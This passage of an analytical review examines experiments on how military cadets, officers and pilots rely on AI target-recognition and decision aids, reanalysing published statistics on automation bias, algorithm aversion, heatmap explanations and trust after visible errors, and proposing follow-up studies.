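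So a right label might have more than halved the odds of a correct decision, or more than doubled them. For example, cadets correctly spare the man with the camera 32% of the time when the label is wrong. With a right label, that figure could be anywhere from 17% to 52%, a difference that would matter greatly to an army.

That calculation also mistakenly leaves the second label term at −1 when it changes the first. Standard effects coding gives a right label 1 on the first term and 0 on the second. With that coding, the estimated difference is 0.14 rather than zero, and the odds ratio runs from about 0.6 to 2.3, assuming equal numbers of clips with each label. The researchers almost certainly fitted the model with the standard coding, since averaging over all the clips then reproduces their published score for every type of label to within about 0.2 percentage points, and the other coding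 does not.

The largest label effect appeared in the blurred rifle and camera clips. For a man in military clothing with a rifle, the published accuracy is 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label (72% with standard coding). If that difference is real, a box on the screen helped the cadets even when its label was wrong, perhaps because it drew their eyes to the man's hands.

Chance is at least as good an explanation. The coefficient is −0.55 with a standard error of 0.31, and a value that far from zero would turn up about 8% of the time if there were no effect. With eight label coefficients, the chance of finding at least one like it is close to 50%. The researchers mark the clothing effect in clear video as significant, but its coefficient is −0.27 with a standard error of 0.15, which is hardly stronger evidence. Neither result reaches the usual two-sided 5% threshold, so both deserve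 the same caution.

The models also had no interaction term between label and object, which could have hidden an effect. If any label, right or wrong, made cadets more willing to fire, they would do better on rifle clips and worse on camera clips. These changes would largely cancel out, and the models would show almost no effect even though the labels had led cadets to shoot more harmless people.

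A larger study could narrow the range. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 41% to 51%, a study would need roughly 390 decisions with each type of label, even if each person's decisions were independent of one another. The blurred round had about 54 decisions with each type in the rifle and camera clips.

### Whom the cadets shot by mistake

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that cadets tended to hesitate before firing. They report that in the clear round, cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. In the blurred round, the figures were 86.0% and 62.8%.

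The text's description of these figures can't be right. Half the clips showed an armed person, so the overall score in the clear round would have to be close to the average of 96.1% and 68.9%, which is 82.5%, but the published score is 77.6%. The description also conflicts with the researchers' own model, in which cadets did much better on rifles than on cameras.

The caption of the chart that holds these figures describes them differently, as sorted by what the participant decided. On that reading, 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire were correct and 68.9% of the shots were. This produces an overall score of 77.6% if cadets fired in about 68% of the clips:

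*0.68 × 68.9% + 0.32 × 96.1% ≈ 77.6%*

Correct shots then make up 46.9% of all clips and correct decisions to hold fire 30.7%. If half the clips showed an armed person, cadets were right about 94% of armed people and 61% of unarmed ones. The researchers don't report these two percentages, which are calculated from their published figures, but their model gives the same values. The fit is slightly off, since the caption's figures imply that 48% of the clips showed an armed person rather than 50%, but the reading in the text fits far worse.

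The same arithmetic for the blurred round gives about 90% for armed people and 49% for unarmed ones. So the cadets rarely failed to shoot an attacker. Their main error was shooting people who threatened nobody, nearly always the man with the camera. The Australian Army Research Centre's blog post also reports that many participants shot him.

An army that believed the text might train its gunners to fire with less hesitation. On the corrected reading, it should do the opposite.

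### The clips in which the cadets could not see well

The researchers present one set of scores by label as covering only the rifle and camera clips. In clear video, cadets were right 78.6% of the time with right labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with wrong ones. These scores average 77.6%, which matches the cadets' score for both series together, not their 61.1% for the rifle and camera clips alone. The scores for blurred video (69.4%, 66.7% and 72.2%) average 69.4%, which is also the overall figure for that round. Both sets seem to pool the two series, which hides how badly the cadets did on one of them.

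The published coefficients allow an estimate for each series separately:

| Clips | Right label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun or phone, clear | 96% | 94% | 93% |
| Gun or phone, blurred | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| Rifle or camera, clear | 61% | 63% | 59% |
| Rifle or camera, blurred | 50% | 41% | 54% |

The researchers describe the scenes as generally straightforward. That is fair for the guns and phones, where cadets needed little help and no label could have raised their scores much, but not for the rifles and cameras. According to the same coefficients, cadets shot the man with the rifle 93% of the time and the man with the camera 70% of the time in the clear round, compared with about 81% and 85% in the blurred round. Their sensitivity, *d′*, fell from about 0.9 to roughly zero, meaning they could no longer tell the two objects apart.

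The researchers chose an unusually shaped camera because soldiers and software will both meet unfamiliar objects in war. A correct label could have prevented many mistakes in this scene, but the cadets were right half the time even when the label was correct, the same as if they had guessed.

### What the cadets said about the labels

When the cadets rated the effect of correct labels in clear video, 51.8% of their answers were "not at all", 29.1% were "positively" and 19.1% were "negatively". In blurred video, only about 38% of answers about correct labels were "not at all". For wrong labels, 34.2% of answers in the clear round and 45.2% in the blurred round were "negatively".

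Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues infer that cadets relied on the labels somewhat more when they could not see well. The cadets' decisions do not confirm this. A cadet may notice a label, find it distracting and still make the same decision he would have made without it.

Some of the answers look odd at first. Why would a right label have a negative effect, or a wrong one a positive effect? The researchers suggest that cadets who had misread the scene disliked a label that contradicted them and welcomed one that agreed with them. If so, such answers should be about as common as wrong decisions, and they nearly are:

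| Label and video | Wrong decisions | Answers that fit a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, clear | 21.4% | 19.1% said "negatively" |
| Right label, blurred | 30.6% | 24.5% said "negatively" |
| Wrong label, clear | 24.1% | 19.4% said "positively" |
| Wrong label, blurred | 27.8% | 22.1% said "positively" |

The match is only suggestive, because the figures are group totals and the cadets who gave the odd answers may not be the ones who made the mistakes. Some cadets may also have been misled by a wrong label and then said it had helped. But in the clear round, cadets made nearly as many mistakes with no label (21.8%) as with a wrong one, so wrong labels probably didn't cause most of the mistakes in that round.

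The cadets were also very confident in their decisions, even when they decided wrongly or the label was wrong. Confidence was higher in the blurred round than in the clear one, although the cadets in the blurred round made more mistakes. This is surprising, because they knew they could not see properly, but the different mix of cadets in the two rounds might explain it.

### The argument from direct perception

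Dobos and colleagues argue that people often give more weight to what they see for themselves than to what they learn second-hand, especially in moral or high-stakes decisions.

They connect this to familiarity bias, a preference for tools and methods one knows well, even when one accepts that new ones work as well or better. The gunner has relied on his eyes all his life, but he has used the detector for only 20 minutes and doesn't know how it produces the label "rifle".

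The argument explains why Skitka's students and the Patriot crew did defer to the machine, since unlike the gunner, they had no direct view to check its output against.

If the argument is right, however, operators should follow the aid more as their own view gets worse. The blurred rifle and camera clips offered a test of this. The cadets could barely judge these clips by eye, but the labels still had no clear effect on their decisions.

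The argument may still hold if an operator's trust in the aid depends on how well he thinks he can see. A cadet who mistakes a camera for a rifle thinks he sees a rifle clearly and doesn't need help. When the screen displays "camera", he concludes that the software is wrong. This explanation fits the cadets' confidence, but it would be bad news for optimists, because the aid would be least able to correct an operator when his mistake is most convincing to him.

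A simpler explanation is that the labels carried no information, since half were wrong and there were only two possible objects, so the best policy was to ignore them. Bartlett and McCarley's formula for the best cut-off gives the same answer. When the probability *p* is 50%, *(1 − p) / p* is 1, so the label should not make the gunner more or less willing to fire.

The cadets did not know the exact proportion, but they had several reasons to be wary. Dobos and colleagues acknowledge that their warning may have led some participants to disregard the labels. Many cadets also reported that they stopped trusting the AI after catching its first mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues add that news coverage of AI in Gaza and Ukraine, or of chatbot errors, may have made the cadets suspicious before they arrived.

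Dobos and colleagues write that under-reliance may be a real and persistent problem. The cadets did disregard correct labels, which is under-reliance in the narrow sense. But it is sensible to disregard a source that is wrong half the time, and doing so is weak evidence of how someone would treat a detector with a good record.

The setting may also have contributed. Some participants found the clips slow, and with 20 seconds to look at one person, they had little need for a label to save them time. The same actors and scenes recurred with small changes, so cadets could easily have guessed that the researchers were testing the labels and been wary of them.

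A follow-up could separate the two main explanations by showing the same blurred clips to two groups. For one group, half the labels would be wrong, as before. For the other, 80% would be right, and the researchers would say so in the briefing. If the second group still ignored the labels, that would strongly support the argument from direct perception. If they followed the labels, the 2024 cadets were probably just reacting to bad ones.

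Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest making the labels more reliable and displaying the software's confidence in each one. It would be better to test these changes separately, because if researchers introduced both at once and cadets began to follow the labels, nobody would know which change had caused it.

### Easy scenes and hard ones

The study's firmest result is that cadets given a wrong label in the clear gun and phone clips still made the correct decision about 93% of the time. Skitka's students, by contrast, followed roughly two-thirds of their aid's wrong instructions. The result counts against a strong version of the pessimists' view, in which operators follow a label over what they can plainly see. It counts much less against a weak version, because the study was too small to rule out wrong labels causing ten extra mistakes in every hundred clips. That error rate would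 matter to a force making thousands of such decisions.

The same clips also give little reason for optimism about the aid. An operator who is right 94% of the time without help makes only six mistakes in a hundred that the aid could prevent. Buying a detector for such scenes would be a poor use of money even if soldiers trusted it completely.

The study does not settle the question for objects that are hard to see, because its scenes with such objects involved too few decisions and their labels did not deserve trust. It acknowledges that more research is needed to settle how vision AI affects ethical decisions. Its claim that worries about vision AI are "premature" is therefore stronger than its data support, at least for people whose equipment looks like a weapon.

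We can learn even less from the study about cases that stay difficult even when the picture is perfect. Every armed person was an enemy to be shot and every unarmed person was harmless, so a cadet who recognised the object had nothing left to decide. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call for ambiguous scenes, which would change that. They also recommend several moving people, less time and a greater variety of actors.

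The argument from direct perception implies different results for different hard cases, so these cases would be a good test of it. When the man on the roof talks into his phone, the gunner cannot tell by looking what the man is saying. With no perception of his own to prefer over the aid's label, he should be influenced far more by "probable spotter" than the cadets were by "rifle". In a feigned surrender, the gunner can clearly see the raised hands, so if an aid warned him of a pistol under the man's jacket, he should be inclined to trust what he sees over the warning.

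## Whether expertise, stakes and explanations change reliance

Skitka's students followed about two-thirds of their aid's wrong instructions, but labels had no clear effect on whom the Canberra cadets shot. Both results could be right if reliance depends on who is using the aid, how much harm a mistake would cause, and whether the aid explains its advice. The students were civilians pressing buttons in a simulated cockpit, while the cadets were future officers deciding whether to kill somebody. Other researchers have studied these conditions in larger experiments, mostly with simpler targets than the gunner's.

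### An aircraft task in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would fall in between. They took the idea from the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

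To test this, they asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants first did five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds, and some of the aircraft's identifying features were partly or completely hidden.

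After each answer, a "team member" offered advice, and participants could change their minds. The researchers varied three things about the advice:

- whether it came from an AI or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had been through extensive testing and training or was still going through it
- whether the advice was right or wrong

That makes eight conditions, and in a ninth, the control, participants got no advice and could not revise their answer.

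Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This understates how often they changed their answer when the advice contradicted it, because it includes rounds in which the advice matched their first answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted about half of all first answers, regardless of their accuracy. If participants rarely changed an answer that matched the advice, they changed their answer in about 46% of disagreements.

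The researchers combined people's knowledge, familiarity and experience of AI into a background index from 0 to 1. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom, rose to 25%, and fell to 16% at the top. The curve comes from a logistic regression in which *x* is the index:

*log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289x − 1.547x²*

The 16% is the curve's value at an index of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above 0.86, where the curve gives about 19%. The best-informed participants were therefore about as likely to switch as those with no background, and the whole rise and fall spans only five or six percentage points.

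Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias, but their measure counts switches to right and wrong advice equally. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own answer to anybody else's.

The other effects were small too. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by 1.7 points, and each extra practice round participants got right lowered it by 1.1 points. Switching was 3.5 points higher in the harder rounds. That fits the argument from direct perception, since people should follow an aid more when they can see less. But the harder rounds always came last, so tiredness could also explain the increase.

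The 4.5-point increase in switching with AI advice in one of the models is probably an artefact of the control rounds. About 10,000 of the model's 90,160 rounds were control rounds, in which nobody could switch. If people switched 23% of the time after both AI and human advice, counting the control rounds as "no switch" would lower the average for all rounds without AI advice to 18.4%. That would produce a gap of 4.6 points even though the source of the advice made no difference.

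### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When analyzing right and wrong advice, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's answer against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
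|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials coded as rejecting right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two groups differed by about ten percentage points in how often they followed wrong advice. In the regression, cadets had about 61% lower odds of following it, with a 95% range from 19% to 81%. This is good evidence that the groups differed, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

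Cadets also switched less often than the public overall. The summary tables give rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while the discussion of the results gives 6.5% and 11.6%. Kahn and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but in both sets of figures the cadets switched a little over half as often.

The researchers concluded from the third row of the table that cadets were just as reluctant as the public to accept good advice, but their counts give reason to doubt this. The 236 cadets completed five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total. About 524 of those rounds should have included AI advice, because four of the nine conditions did. The published total is 516, so it seems to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, not just those in which the AI contradicted the cadet.

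The researchers also counted participants as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then learned that the AI agreed would have no reason to change, and would apparently count as having rejected good advice.

That would explain why cadets seemed to reject correct advice so often. The AI should have been right in about 258 of the 516 trials, and the researchers coded 229 of those (89%) as rejections. If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, only about 59 of the 258 trials contained a mistake for the AI to correct. Cadets accepted the correction in about 29 of them (258 − 229), or roughly half. By the same calculation, the public accepted about a fifth of the AI's corrections.

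These estimates are rough because they assume that people did as well under time pressure as in practice and that exactly half the advice was right. Still, the cadets may have been better than the public at both accepting good advice and refusing bad advice.

Cadets also considered how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of trials when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not, whereas the public switched about equally often in both cases. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets. Considering the testing did not help them in this experiment, because both advisers were wrong equally often. A real aid's test record should give some indication of how often it is wrong, and an operator who takes that into account is closer to calibrated reliance.

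### Training, selection or knowledge of AI

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in military technology and working with AI may explain the difference. Because every cadet receives this training, the experiment has no untrained cadets for comparison, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot definitively prove the training's effect. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) leaves out that reservation.

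Selection is at least as plausible an explanation. West Point chooses its cadets, and the 236 were the 45% who responded to an emailed invitation. The public scored 52% in the practice rounds, which is close to guessing and suggests that some of them did not understand the task or did not try very hard. People who answer carelessly will also change their answers carelessly. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of effort.

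The practice scores also count against an assumption of the earlier survey. Horowitz and Kahn justified using the general public partly by saying they had no reason to expect military personnel to identify aircraft differently, but the cadets were much better at it.

Cadets also knew more about AI, averaging 0.41 on the background index against 0.25 for the public. But in the regression, background had no detectable effect on whether people followed wrong advice. The researchers modeled the effect as a straight line, which could miss the rise and then fall that their theory predicts.

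The earlier curve also makes an awkward prediction about the cadets. It peaks at an index of about 0.42:

*x = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547) ≈ 0.42*

A typical cadet would therefore be close to the most suggestible point on the curve. The two studies weighted the index differently, but applying the earlier survey's weights to the cadets' scores moves their average only to about 0.39. Kahn and colleagues place the cadets past the peak. The earlier survey's unadjusted averages support that reading, because they peak at around 0.2. Because these estimates of the peak differ so much, the theory can't explain much about why the cadets did better.

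Nationality and timing might also matter. The cadets were at an American academy, the public came from nine countries, and the regression did not adjust for country. The public took the survey in 2022, so the cadets had three more years of news about chatbots and their mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. The first point is right about the task, but a change in how people regard AI could still affect how they treat its advice.

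Skitka's second experiment provides better evidence that training can work, because students followed fewer wrong instructions after an explanation of automation bias. A military academy could test this on its own cadets by randomly assigning half of a year group to take a course on automation bias before the aircraft task and the other half to take it afterwards. Selection, nationality and the date would then be the same for both halves.

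### Collateral damage and algorithm aversion

Nobody in the aircraft task had to decide whether to fire. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky came closer to that decision in *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. They built a replica of a real military targeting aid and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

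*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, describes the basic comparison, in which participants assess intelligence from either an AI or human analysts about a target in a simulated scenario. If people defer to machines, they should approve more strikes when the intelligence comes from the AI.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve strikes on the word of human intelligence officers than on that of an AI system, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

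An officer should approve fewer strikes when more civilians are likely to die, whoever recommends them, so the finding about stakes concerns the gap between the two sources. With invented approval rates, it would look like this:

| Expected collateral damage | Human analysts | AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| High | 50% | 38% | 12 points |

Here, high stakes would have raised algorithm aversion by eight points. Shereshevsky reports the direction of the real effect but not its size, so a commander can't yet tell whether it would prevent many strikes or very few.

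The result is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's judgement to a person's, but weaker evidence that they catch the machine's mistakes. In the invented example, officers trust the AI less than human analysts but still approve 76% of its strikes when collateral damage is low. If they approved right and wrong targets equally often, they would approve about three-quarters of the wrong ones.

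Moral buffering predicts that officers will approve more strikes when they can share responsibility with software. The experiment suggests that other considerations outweighed this effect, at least where there would be no real investigation into who was to blame. An officer may feel safer defending a decision based on a colleague's report than one based on a program he can't question. If so, fear of blame would make him more cautious about AI.

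A gunner might not react the same way as an officer considering a recommended air strike, because rejecting the AI's label "medic" may lead the gunner to shoot the man, whereas rejecting the strike kills nobody immediately.

Even officers who are sceptical of each recommendation may approve more strikes in total when an AI proposes the targets. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with an AI that proposes 50 a day. If officers approved 80% of the human analysts' targets and only 40% of the AI's, they would approve 80 strikes a year from the analysts and 7,300 from the AI. He presents this as a theoretical argument, and it does not depend on automation bias. Armed forces have often held back from lawful attacks partly because they could not find or strike every target.

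### How a heatmap explains a label

In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky writes that the gap between AI and human intelligence disappeared when participants received more detailed information. For vision AI, the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the label.

One way to make a heatmap is to cover a small patch of the picture, run the detector again and record how much the score changes:

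*importance of a patch = score with the patch visible − score with the patch covered*

The program repeats this for every patch and shows the most important ones in the brightest colours. If a detector gives a ship a 55% score for "military", and the score falls to 30% when the program covers an object on the bow, that object contributed 25 points. If covering a patch of sea changes nothing, that patch stays uncoloured. Other methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, which is faster because the program doesn't have to rerun the detector for every patch.

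*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, by the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, illustrates the idea with the example of a submarine crew looking at a fishing boat through a periscope. The software can't classify the boat as military or civilian, so it displays a warning that it needs the operator's input. The operator then opens a view with a separate heatmap for each possible label. The heatmap for "military" highlights a harpoon, so the operator can see that the software has mistaken fishing equipment for a sign of a warship.

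The heatmap works here because the operator knows what a harpoon is. It shows where the evidence for the label was, but the operator has to know that the evidence is bad. The example is a designers' mock-up, and a real operator at a periscope might not recognise the harpoon.

The heatmap would help less with the man and his camera. If the detector calls the camera a rifle, the heatmap will probably highlight the camera. A gunner who also mistakes the camera for a rifle may become more certain when he sees it highlighted. The heatmap could have looked much the same if the man had been carrying a rifle.

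So a heatmap should be most useful when the detector has relied on something irrelevant, such as a pole behind the man, and least useful when the object is ambiguous. It can't help an operator who gets no label, because there is no score to explain.

### Catching wrong labels or accepting all of them

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, attributes the recent boom in research on explanations to concern about systems whose decisions nobody can trace. But an operator may accept a label more readily just because it comes with a reason, whether or not the reason is good. These invented figures show two ways an explanation could change how often people accept right and wrong labels:

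| | Accept right labels | Accept wrong labels | Correct decisions if 80% of labels are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 68% |
| Explanation that only persuades | 85% | 55% | 77% |
| Explanation that helps people check | 80% | 25% | 79% |

The persuasive explanation makes people accept more of the aid's labels, whether right or wrong. Because most labels are right, their overall score still improves nearly as much as with the useful explanation. A researcher who reported only the overall score could easily conclude that the persuasive explanation had helped people tell right labels from wrong ones. The gap between the two scores would widen in the field if the aid became less accurate, for instance because the enemy had started painting its rifles.

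The clearest experiments on whether explanations change reliance come from civilian tasks. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. But in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance when a maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to check.

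These results may differ because people check an explanation only when that is easier than working out the answer themselves. A highlighted route through a maze is easy to trace, and a wall across it proves it wrong. Highlighted words in a review may draw attention to the relevant passage, but they can't show in the same way that the AI has misread it. The harpoon is closer to the maze, and the camera to the review.

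Kahn and colleagues cite similar findings that the most effective designs against automation bias get people to check the aid's output independently. They also cite evidence that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

*Black Box Warfare* doesn't settle whether its explanations improved participants' judgement. According to the abstract, they promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations. But a smaller gap between how participants treated AI and human intelligence could mean that they accepted more good recommendations, more bad ones or both. The gap would also shrink if the extra information made participants more doubtful about the human analysts. An army that took less aversion to AI as proof of better judgement might approve more bad strikes.

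Researchers could test heatmaps for the gunner with two kinds of wrong "rifle" label. In half the mislabeled clips, the detector would mistake a pole behind the man for part of a weapon. In the other half, it would mistake the camera in his hands for a rifle. If heatmaps help operators check labels, they should prevent many mistakes in the first half and few in the second. If operators fired more often with heatmaps in both halves, and also when the label was right, the heatmaps would only be making them more willing to fire.

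### Aircraft, strike targets and people

In the two aircraft experiments, every aircraft was military, either friendly or enemy, so participants could not make the *Vincennes* crew's mistake of taking an airliner for an attacker. Participants had to identify each aircraft by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail, and once they recognised these features, no legal question remained. Neither experiment tested cases involving protected persons, informants or deception.

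*Black Box Warfare* included civilians only as collateral damage that participants had to weigh before approving a strike. Weighing that damage is a different legal decision from deciding whether the target himself is protected. The reported comparisons concern the source of the intelligence, the expected damage and the amount of information. They don't show whether officers would notice that an AI had mistaken an informant's relative for the informant, or a medic for a fighter.

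Explanations could even make deception harder to detect. If software labelled a man feigning surrender as "surrendering", the heatmap explaining that label would highlight his raised hands. His hands are raised, so a gunner who checked the explanation carefully would find nothing wrong with it.

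## What a visible error does to later trust

To find out whether operators follow wrong labels, researchers have to show them some. But an operator who notices a wrong label may treat every later label differently. Many of the Canberra cadets said they stopped trusting the aid after the first mistake they caught. If soldiers do the same in service, an army could lose the benefit of a good aid after one wrong label. This loss of trust also makes tests harder to interpret, because most of the decisions in a session may come from people who no longer trust the aid.

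### Camouflaged soldiers at Fort Sill

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues showed students at Cameron University in Oklahoma slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base. The students had to say whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier, and a decision aid gave its own answer. In three studies, students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

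The explanation restored reliance even when that reliance was unwarranted. A gunner might similarly be told that the detector sometimes mistakes a long lens for a barrel. Ideally, he would then check "rifle" labels on long objects more carefully and accept the others more readily. But he might instead become more forgiving of every mistake. Researchers could tell which had happened by measuring his reliance on both kinds of label.

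How much trust should one error cost? Suppose an operator thinks an aid is equally likely to be good (right 80% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). After one wrong label, the chance that it is the good one falls from 50% to 29%:

*0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29*

Two correct labels in a row would bring it back to about 51%. So a careful operator should lose some trust after one error but regain it fairly quickly if the aid then performs well.

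### Algorithm aversion after a mistake

People also seem to forgive their own mistakes more easily than a machine's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 361 people and a statistical model forecast how well business school students had done, using data from the students' applications. Before the main task, different groups saw how the model had done on 15 students, how they had done themselves, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

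The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts, but those who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model's results and their own saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that was not statistically significant.

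This paper is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, but other researchers often cite it as evidence about how much people use algorithms in general, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*. Its participants who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in themselves. The students at Fort Sill also began by trusting their aid, so a general dislike of machines can't explain either result.

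The results may exaggerate how a gunner would react. The model earned a dollar each time it came within five percentiles of the truth, so $1.78 out of a possible $10 means it did so only about 18% of the time. Participants saw a model that usually missed, although by less than they did. A detector that is right on four clips out of five would make a better impression.

The effect also seems to have been weaker when the model had a larger advantage. In another of the studies, 1,036 people ranked American states by airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice the model's. The published test statistics allow a rough comparison, using a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect):

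*φ = √(χ² / N)*

The association between seeing both sets of results and rejecting the model was about 0.38 in the business school study and 0.15 in the airline study. The studies also differed in their participants and in how many forecasts those participants saw, so the model's advantage may not explain the gap.

None of these participants saw an error-free model, so the studies can't separate the effect of seeing errors from the effect of seeing any results at all.

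*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the same researchers (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), suggests one way to repair trust. It reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. This could work for a staff officer with an estimate of civilian deaths, but an officer who wants a strike approved could also use it to lower an estimate from six to five. It wouldn't work for a gunner whose aid shows the label "rifle", because a label can't be modified slightly.

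### Early errors and late ones

An error in the first minute may damage trust more than one after an hour of good advice. Sanchez wrote in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* that earlier research had mostly studied how often an aid erred and had almost completely ignored when the errors occurred.

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) tested how the timing of errors affects trust in 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience. Each sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to control four drones on missions against enemy air defences. In each mission, participants decided which of five radar tracks were real targets and which were decoys. The software gave each track a confidence score, and a score above 80% was a recommendation to attack. After each decision, participants learned whether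 they had been right.

According to the text of the paper, the four missions differed in which recommendations were wrong:

| Mission | Recommendations, in order | Average trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | All five right | 3.82 for missions 2 and 3 together |
| 3 | Three right, then two wrong | |
| 1 | Three wrong, then two right | 2.37 for missions 1 and 4 together |
| 4 | All five wrong | |

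Scielzo and Lin conclude that the aid's accuracy at the start of a mission had a lasting effect on trust and that later changes in accuracy did not significantly shift it. But the mission that began badly had three errors, while the one that began well had two, which could explain part of the difference in trust. Participants in the mission that began badly also had to avoid hostile boats. The paper's text and one of its tables give different orders of errors for missions 3 and 4. The order in the text is more plausible, because the table's order would mean that participants trusted an aid that was always wrong about as much as one that was always right.

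The researchers also found that trust seemed to reset at the start of each mission, which is more encouraging than what the cadets reported. This may be because the pilots and novices learned the truth after each decision, so they could see when the aid had improved. Both researchers work for CAE, the simulator company that funded the study, and one of their aims was to validate a trust rating they had helped develop. That rating was not significantly related to how often participants followed the aid, although scores on a questionnaire given after each mission were.

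Researchers could separate the effect of an error's timing from the effect of the number of errors by showing every participant one wrong label. Half would see it on clip 3 and half on clip 17, and everyone would then judge the same three final clips. If early errors do lasting damage to trust, the clip 3 group would rely less on the aid in those final clips than the clip 17 group, despite having seen 14 correct labels since the error.

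### Mistakes that operators notice

Operators without reports like the pilots' can react only to what looks like an error. A correct "camera" label would have looked wrong to a cadet who mistook the camera for a rifle, and could have made him lose trust in the aid.

An operator who doesn't notice an error has no reason to trust the aid less. If the aid labels a man's camera a "rifle" and the gunner believes it, he shoots the man and keeps trusting the aid unless someone later tells him about the camera. His trust falls after the mistakes he catches, which do the least harm.

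It also matters what kind of error he catches. *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2009) describes an experiment in which participants looked for an enemy target in a series of images. The researchers varied both how reliable the aid was and which type of error it made, and concluded that only a theory with several trust processes could explain how people behaved. For the gunner, this suggests that different errors might affect different later decisions:

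| Error the gunner notices | What he may discount later | Who is then in more danger |
|---|---|---|
| "Rifle" over a medic carrying a stretcher pole | Correct "rifle" labels | His colleagues |
| No label over a man with a rifle | Missing labels | Harmless people whom the aid correctly leaves unlabelled |
| "Medic" over an attacker | Correct "medic" labels | Real medics |

These are predictions rather than test results. A missed threat could also lead a gunner to look more carefully, because he no longer treats a blank screen as safe. But if he becomes nervous and fires more readily, he will put civilians at greater risk.

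A false alarm about a protected person is easier to notice than a missed threat, because the screen shows a box with the wrong label. A miss shows nothing, so the gunner learns of it only if he spots the rifle himself or somebody gets shot. A test with equal numbers of both errors may therefore reduce trust in "rifle" labels more than trust in blank screens. Researchers who then found that participants ignored "rifle" labels might conclude that people dislike threat warnings, when the participants had only noticed more false alarms than misses.

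### Telling operators how reliable the aid is

Another way to limit the damage from an error is to tell operators in advance how often to expect one. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this in 2009 for the Canadian military, and *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises their work. Their simulated aid imitated a device on a soldier's rifle that sends a laser signal to the person he is aiming at. If that person wears a working friendly transponder, it replies. Otherwise, the device can identify the target only as unknown, which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.

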